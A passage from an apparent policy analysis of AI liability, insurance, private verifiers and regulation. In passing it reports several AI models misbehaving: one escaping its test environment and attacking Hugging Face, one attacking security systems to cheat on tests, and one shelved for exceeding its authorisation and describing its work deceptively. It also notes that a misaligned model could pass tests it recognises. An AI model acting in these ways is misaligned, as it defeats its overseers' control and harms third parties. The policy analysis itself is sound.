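One national rule would save developers from following several similar state ones, and it could be stronger than any of them. Replacing SB 53's fines and published reports with the June draft's fines of $1 million a day and twice-yearly audits would be a good exchange. The danger is a weak federal law that also prevents states from passing stronger ones. The June draft's main safety duties and its ban on state rules would both have expired after three years, so Congress would soon have had to decide again.

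### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics say that frontier AI companies support regulation because it would hold back their smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a plan for frontier legislation that includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

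The concern is plausible because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Suppose frameworks, audits and reports cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 2% for one that earns $500 million. Large companies can also lend officials experts to help write the rules.

The existing laws partly address this by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. A start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold does not need a safety framework, and the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of the largest developers. A power to block releases could protect established companies from competition more than these laws do, especially if officials took longer to clear an unfamiliar company's model.

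However, the exemptions also cover some companies that liability deters least. A start-up with few assets could train a dangerous model and have almost nothing to lose in court. Exempting it from paperwork makes sense, but there is less reason to exempt it from a basic safeguard such as isolating a dangerous model during tests. Thresholds based on a model's abilities would address this better than ones based on revenue, though abilities are harder to measure.

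### Private verifiers and safe harbours

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are meant to make up for the government's lack of knowledge about AI. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the general idea "regulatory markets". The government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than an agency would, and competition to keep their standards up to date.

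Some versions give certified developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for meeting a stated standard. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed in 2026. Connecticut has enacted a multiyear pilot under which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has only ordered a study.

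#### What a safe harbour does to the incentive

The running example shows how a safe harbour could help. Under negligence law with a 40% chance that claims succeed, the developer expected to pay $20 million a year without the safeguard and did not buy it. Suppose an IVO will certify the developer only if it installs the safeguard, and certification removes all liability. Leaving aside the IVO's fee, the developer now chooses between spending $20 million on the safeguard and expecting to lose $20 million in court. The $1.5 million that customers would contribute makes the safeguard the cheaper option.

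If the IVO does not require the safeguard, a certified developer has no legal reason to install it, because the developer owes nothing after an accident whatever precautions it takes. The safe harbour then increases the risk if strict liability would otherwise have made the developer install the safeguard. Partial protection could have the same effect. A certificate that halved a strictly liable developer's expected damages would also halve what the safeguard saves it, from $30 million a year to $15 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

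A safe harbour is more worthwhile where liability is weak and the verifier is demanding. Whether or not these conditions hold, victims of the accidents that still happen may go without compensation.

#### Who chooses the verifier

Weil doubts that IVOs would hold developers to high standards, because in most of these proposals the developer chooses and pays its own verifier. An IVO that fails a developer may lose a customer to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop around for a good rating.

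Supporters reply that the government would license the IVOs and could remove any that were too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would also require an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. Supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark consumers trust even though manufacturers pay for the tests.

Weil answers that buyers of electrical goods are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that those buyers trust. Outsiders whom AI might harm have no such influence over its developer. Weil also argues that an agency would need great expertise to catch a lenient IVO, and that a government with that expertise would have much less need for IVOs. Weil would have the providers of compulsory insurance do the checking, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. IVOs might risk very little, because PolicyRisk's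 *HR9925* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as giving them broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

The objection is strong, but it is partly an objection to letting developers choose their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a random group of these factories had auditors randomly assigned to them. A central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

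A government could assign and pay IVOs in the same way, funded by a fee on developers. Rechecking their work would be harder than in Gujarat. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it would ever help someone build a weapon. Officials could more easily recheck simple precautions, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

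## Which neglected safety problems the mechanisms reach

Lawsuits, insurance, contract rules and regulation put the most pressure on a developer when a safety problem meets five conditions.

1. Someone can trace the harm to a developer. Otherwise no victim can sue, and the developer's insurer has no claims to prevent.
2. The developer or its insurer can pay for the loss. The threat of damages adds nothing beyond that amount.
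3. An outsider can check the precaution. Insurers, buyers and regulators cannot reward or demand what they cannot see.
4. Smaller accidents come before a disaster. They give insurers claims to learn from, courts a chance to award near-miss damages and lawmakers a reason to act.
5. The law reaches the developer. Some rule has to cover what the developer did, and a court or an official has to be able to enforce it.

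The mechanisms depend on different conditions. A court needs a harm that can be traced to a defendant that can pay, but it can examine the defendant's precautions after the accident. A regulator can require a precaution against a loss that nobody could pay for, as long as inspectors can check the precaution. An insurer needs all five conditions to some degree.

The table applies the conditions to eight safety problems. Its entries are rough judgements because few of these harms have happened often enough to measure.

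| Problem | Can someone trace the harm? | Can the developer pay? | Can an outsider check the precaution? | Is there a warning? | Does the law reach the developer? | Strongest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by deployed agents | Partly | Usually | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Liability with insurance |
| Damage from testing and internal use | Usually | Up to a point | Yes | Yes | Partly | Regulation |
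| Criminal misuse for cyber or biological attack | Seldom | Cyber often, biological no | Partly | Cyber yes, biological perhaps not | Partly | Regulation |
| Theft of model weights | Seldom | Perhaps not | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | Regulation |
| Release of open weights | Seldom | Often not | Only before release | Too late to help | Not if it is abroad | Regulation |
| Hidden misalignment that tests do not show | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Regulation of containment |
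| Basic alignment research | No | No single loss to pay | Hardly | No | Partly | Insurance through a mutual |
| Harm from many interacting systems | No | Perhaps not | Hardly | Perhaps | Partly | Regulation, through incident reports |

### Accidents by agents

Damage caused by agents that customers already use comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Small failures are common, companies can usually pay for them, and insurers that cover many deployers can learn from the claims. Trout and colleagues find that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, so there may soon be more claims to learn from. Tracing the damage to its cause is the condition hardest to meet, because investigators may be able to tell from logs what an agent did but not whether the model or the deployer's instructions were at fault.

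For accidents during testing and internal use, the condition that fails is legal coverage. Products liability, most purchasing rules and perhaps the EU's AI Act don't cover models that a developer has not released. Lack of knowledge seems to have been a smaller problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company believes they would have. OpenAI therefore already had these safeguards on its products but had apparently not applied them to the test during which the attack happened.

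A rule could not extend those safeguards to every test, because a test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack. But it could require the developer to isolate the test environment and monitor the model, and an inspector could check both. Regulation is therefore the strongest mechanism here, provided that it covers models before release.

### Misuse, theft and open release

A victim of AI-assisted hacking will often be unable to trace the attack to a model. The harm from a biological attack is also likely to go uncompensated and to come without warning, since the first successful attack could be a catastrophe. Regulation before release is the strongest mechanism because it does not depend on a victim suing.

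A regulator could set a minimum score on an independent test of how often a model refuses to help with hacking when users try to get around its restrictions. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score would not measure how many real attacks the refusals prevented, since a criminal can rephrase a request or use another company's model.

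Tracing harm to a developer also fails when a model is stolen, because a victim would have to show that a criminal had used a stolen copy of that particular model. Precautions against theft are easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists encrypting saved copies of the model among its measures, and an auditor could confirm that a developer does this. A rule requiring such precautions is therefore the strongest mechanism, though it may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service. Weil thinks developers may be unable to keep such attackers out and suggests combining rules with direct government help.

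A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so a warning from an early accident comes too late for that model. Weil argues that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified one of its published models and used it to build a biological weapon. But a victim would have to trace the weapon to that model. A judgment against a foreign developer might also be hard to enforce if the company has few assets in the victim's country. Countries could agree by treaty to enforce each other's judgments, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would. A rule requiring tests before publication would be the strongest mechanism for developers within the country that adopted it.

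### Problems with no visible precaution or no culprit

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. If tests do not reveal the misalignment, no outsider can check whether the developer has dealt with it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that the newer model behaved better under those conditions, but a misaligned model that recognised the test would also have behaved well.

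Regulators can avoid part of this difficulty by requiring precautions that work whatever the model's aims are, such as isolation and monitoring. These limit what a misaligned model can do but do not correct its aims. They also become harder to maintain as customers give models access to more of their systems.

Basic alignment research fails the condition on tracing because nobody can show that a discovery no one made would have prevented an accident, whereas a victim can sometimes show that a developer left out a known precaution.

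Tracing also fails when many systems interact. Suppose AI purchasing agents at 50 companies react to a false report of a shortage and empty the warehouses. The rush would have happened with any 49, so each developer can argue that its own model made no difference. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers support a shared research body to study failures of this kind, much as car insurers paid for crash tests. They also want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents and to set up a database for voluntary, anonymous reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Requiring incident reports is the most useful step a regulator could take now, because no one yet knows which precautions to demand.

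All eight problems would be harder to address with these mechanisms if governments took over AI development. Weil notes that states often shield themselves from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

### Safety research that rivals can use

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for new precautions, but only to the extent that they make its own accidents rarer. Weil describes safety research as a public good, because one company can use a finding without leaving less of it for others, and a finding in use is hard to keep secret for long.

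Suppose five developers are strictly liable and can pay for all the harm they do. A $40 million research project would let each one cut its chance of causing a $10 billion accident by 0.15 percentage points over the period when the finding is useful. Each would save $15 million in expected damages, or $75 million in total, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend $40 million to save $15 million.

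In general, a project that costs *C* and saves each of *n* developers an amount *b* is worth doing when *n* × *b* ≥ *C*, but a single developer will pay for it only when *b* ≥ *C*. Making each developer pay for more of its own harm cannot solve this problem, because all five developers already pay for all the harm they cause.

The shortage is smaller for research that also improves a product. Developers have put a lot of work into training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models both safer and more useful. Trout suspects the shortage is mainly in exploratory work, which is expensive to start, has uncertain results, and can be copied by rivals.

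A mutual could solve much of this problem. If it covered all five developers for the full $10 billion each, it would save $75 million in expected claims, well above the project's $40 million cost. With the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes, it would save only $15 million. It would need to cover about $5.3 billion per developer for the project to pay for itself. The members could still agree to contribute $8 million each, because each would save $15 million through lower premiums and smaller uninsured losses. Trout compares compulsory membership to joining a research venture that none of the companies would have started alone.

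Shared liability would mainly encourage developers to publish findings that someone has already paid for. Suppose that each of five developers has only $5 billion, and that the other four must pay whatever the responsible company cannot. A developer that gave its findings to its rivals would cut its expected share of their unpaid losses by $7.5 million, so it would have a reason to publish them. Its own accidents would also cost it $7.5 million less, but the total saving of $15 million would still not be enough for it to pay for the project alone.

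Under a general rule, officials could charge every developer $8 million and spend the money on the project. They would have to choose the research well, which is difficult in a young field. They could instead order each developer to spend a certain amount on safety, but a company could comply by relabelling work it was already doing on its products.

Even a well-funded mutual would not support some kinds of safety research. Trout expects insurers to support better ways of controlling untrustworthy agents, tests for dangerous abilities, and possibly interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. They would have little reason to support an entirely new way of building AI that had no bearing on the systems they insure. Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory research, and Weil also suggests prizes and private philanthropy.

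### Races that no court can stop

A developer can also make the world more dangerous by pushing its rivals to rush. If a rival then cut its testing short and caused an accident, the first developer would owe nothing, because the chain of events would be too long for any court to hold it liable, as with Meta in Weil's example.

Racing is a problem even when every company is fully liable for its own accidents. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to skip a final month of testing. Skipping it adds $100 million to a developer's expected damages. If only one skips it, that developer releases sooner and takes $300 million of profit from the other. The table shows how the first developer would fare compared with both testing.

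| | Rival tests | Rival skips the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | No change | Loses $300 million |
| Developer skips the testing | Gains $200 million | Loses $100 million |

Each developer does better by skipping the month of testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip it, neither gets ahead, and each is $100 million worse off than if both had tested. Liability would prevent this only if skipping the testing added more than $300 million to a developer's expected damages. Even fully liable companies will accept more danger when the prize for being first is bigger.

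Trout adds that AI companies may be competing for more than money. Leaders of these companies have described the race to build highly capable AI as one that could decide humanity's future. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

Insurance premiums alone would not change the choice in the table either, because a premium that matched the added risk would cost the same $100 million. But an insurer can refuse to cover a company that has not finished its tests, and it has no stake in which of its customers wins the race. A mutual that covered both developers could require the final month of testing, which would benefit both. Trout therefore expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety without ending the race. The requirement would not bind developers outside the mutual,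 so they could still hurry.

Shared liability would make a developer that rushes pay for some of the harm caused by rivals that rush in response. If a rival caused $10 billion of damage and could pay only half, the first developer would owe the other $5 billion, and victims would not have to prove that the first developer had started a race. But the first developer would owe nothing if the rival could pay in full.

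A rule requiring everyone to do the month of testing would be the most direct remedy, since neither developer would have to trust the other. But the rule would apply only in the country that adopted it, and Weil warns that strict national laws could push AI development abroad. Weil would therefore add international coordination.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that companies want some assurance about their rivals. The April 2025 version of its safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, though agreement looked difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-signed that November, proposed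 shared safety standards for the industry.

Developers can still take some precautions despite the race. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### What would have happened anyway

A mechanism's contribution is only the safety that developers would not have provided without it. It can lead developers to adopt safeguards sooner, strengthen them or use different kinds. In the running example, this contribution is large if the danger lasts ten years.

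| What changes | Without the mechanism | With the mechanism | Expected harm prevented over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer installs the safeguard after two years | It installs the safeguard at once | $60 million |
| Level | It installs a weaker version, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident to 0.3% | It installs the full version, which cuts the chance to 0.2% | $100 million |
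| Kind | It spends only on precautions that customers notice | It installs the safeguard | $300 million |

If someone knew only that the law required the safeguard and that the developer had it, they might credit the law with $300 million in all three cases. That would be five times too much in the first case.

Developers had promised some safeguards before the recent laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eleven covered the security of model weights. A law that only required such policies would change little at those companies. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to new legal requirements, but it keeps a separate framework for its own approach, parts of which go beyond the law.

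OpenAI also tightened its testing in 2026 before any court, insurer, buyer or regulator is known to have ordered it to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. During the pause, OpenAI improved isolation and network controls and expanded monitoring, measures very similar to the $20 million safeguard.

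An earlier rule requiring those measures would therefore mainly have made OpenAI act before the attack instead of after it, which might have prevented the attack. A rule might do more at a company that has not yet had such an accident. It could also keep the safeguards in place once the memory of the attack fades.

#### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it can be to identify what made a developer act. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Jain also mentioned how the model described its work to users. Ray (2026) reported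 in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company saw high levels of deception.

The immediate cause was OpenAI's own standard. What made the company set that standard and keep to it is less clear.

OpenAI may have held the model back partly to protect its sales, because an agent that does more than its user asked and then misreports its work is a poor product, even if it never harms outsiders. If so, the decision is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would spend to protect outsiders.

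The attack on Hugging Face is another possible cause. OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds after the attack, and the same model might have passed the old ones. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was also facing resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The White House was about to announce its safety accord with the industry, and several families and the state of Florida were suing OpenAI.

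The law could also have contributed, since a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine under SB 53. But the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already barred the release of highly capable models until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risks. It left the final decision to the company's leaders, who could accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group. The law may have made them more likely to accept that advice, but nobody outside the company can tell.

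OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by delaying. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power, and a company that cannot serve more customers has less to gain from a new release. None of the reports on the shelved model gives this as a reason.

These causes could also have worked together. If the leaders would have released the model had either the earlier attack or the threat of a fine been absent, both were necessary, and it makes no sense to give each half the credit. Better evidence would come from OpenAI's internal discussions, or from comparing several decisions by developers that face different laws.

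### Why someone has to invent the test first

Outside safety work can make a mechanism usable, because an insurer or a regulator can demand only tests and safeguards that exist. Before the Hugging Face attack, an insurer could have told a developer to make sure its agents did not cheat, but would have had trouble writing that into a contract. OpenAI's later test gives a result that a contract could use. For example, an insurance policy could require that a model's attacks on the surrounding security systems occur in fewer than 1% of trials.

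Turning a finding into such a requirement takes several steps. A researcher has to notice a way that models fail and turn it into a test that others can repeat. Someone then has to show that the result predicts behaviour outside the test. After that, a standards body can write the test down, auditors can learn to run it, and an insurer or a regulator can require it. Developers can do some of this themselves, but a company has little reason to publish a test that its own model would fail. Insurers and regulators would also trust a test more if it came from someone who does not sell the model.

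Insurers may be slow to pay for this work. Trout and colleagues describe much of what insurers need, including shared data and standards, as public goods. Many of the things insurers need are useful only once others exist, so no company wants to build the first one. For example, an audit standard is of little use without trained auditors, and few people will train as auditors until insurers or buyers ask for audits.

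This makes it harder to say what outside research achieves. Suppose nobody has yet designed the safeguard in the running example, and an insurer would require it as soon as someone did. The research and the insurer's requirement would together prevent $30 million of expected harm a year, but neither would prevent any of it alone. The insurer would have no safeguard to require without the research, and no developer would pay $20 million a year for a safeguard that customers do not value unless an insurer required it. The researchers would deserve less credit if the insurer would soon have paid for the same work.

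Outside research may therefore add most where developers and insurers are least likely to do the work themselves. A strong example would be a test for misalignment that still works when the model recognises that it is being tested. Regulators could then check for misalignment, which they can now only try to contain.
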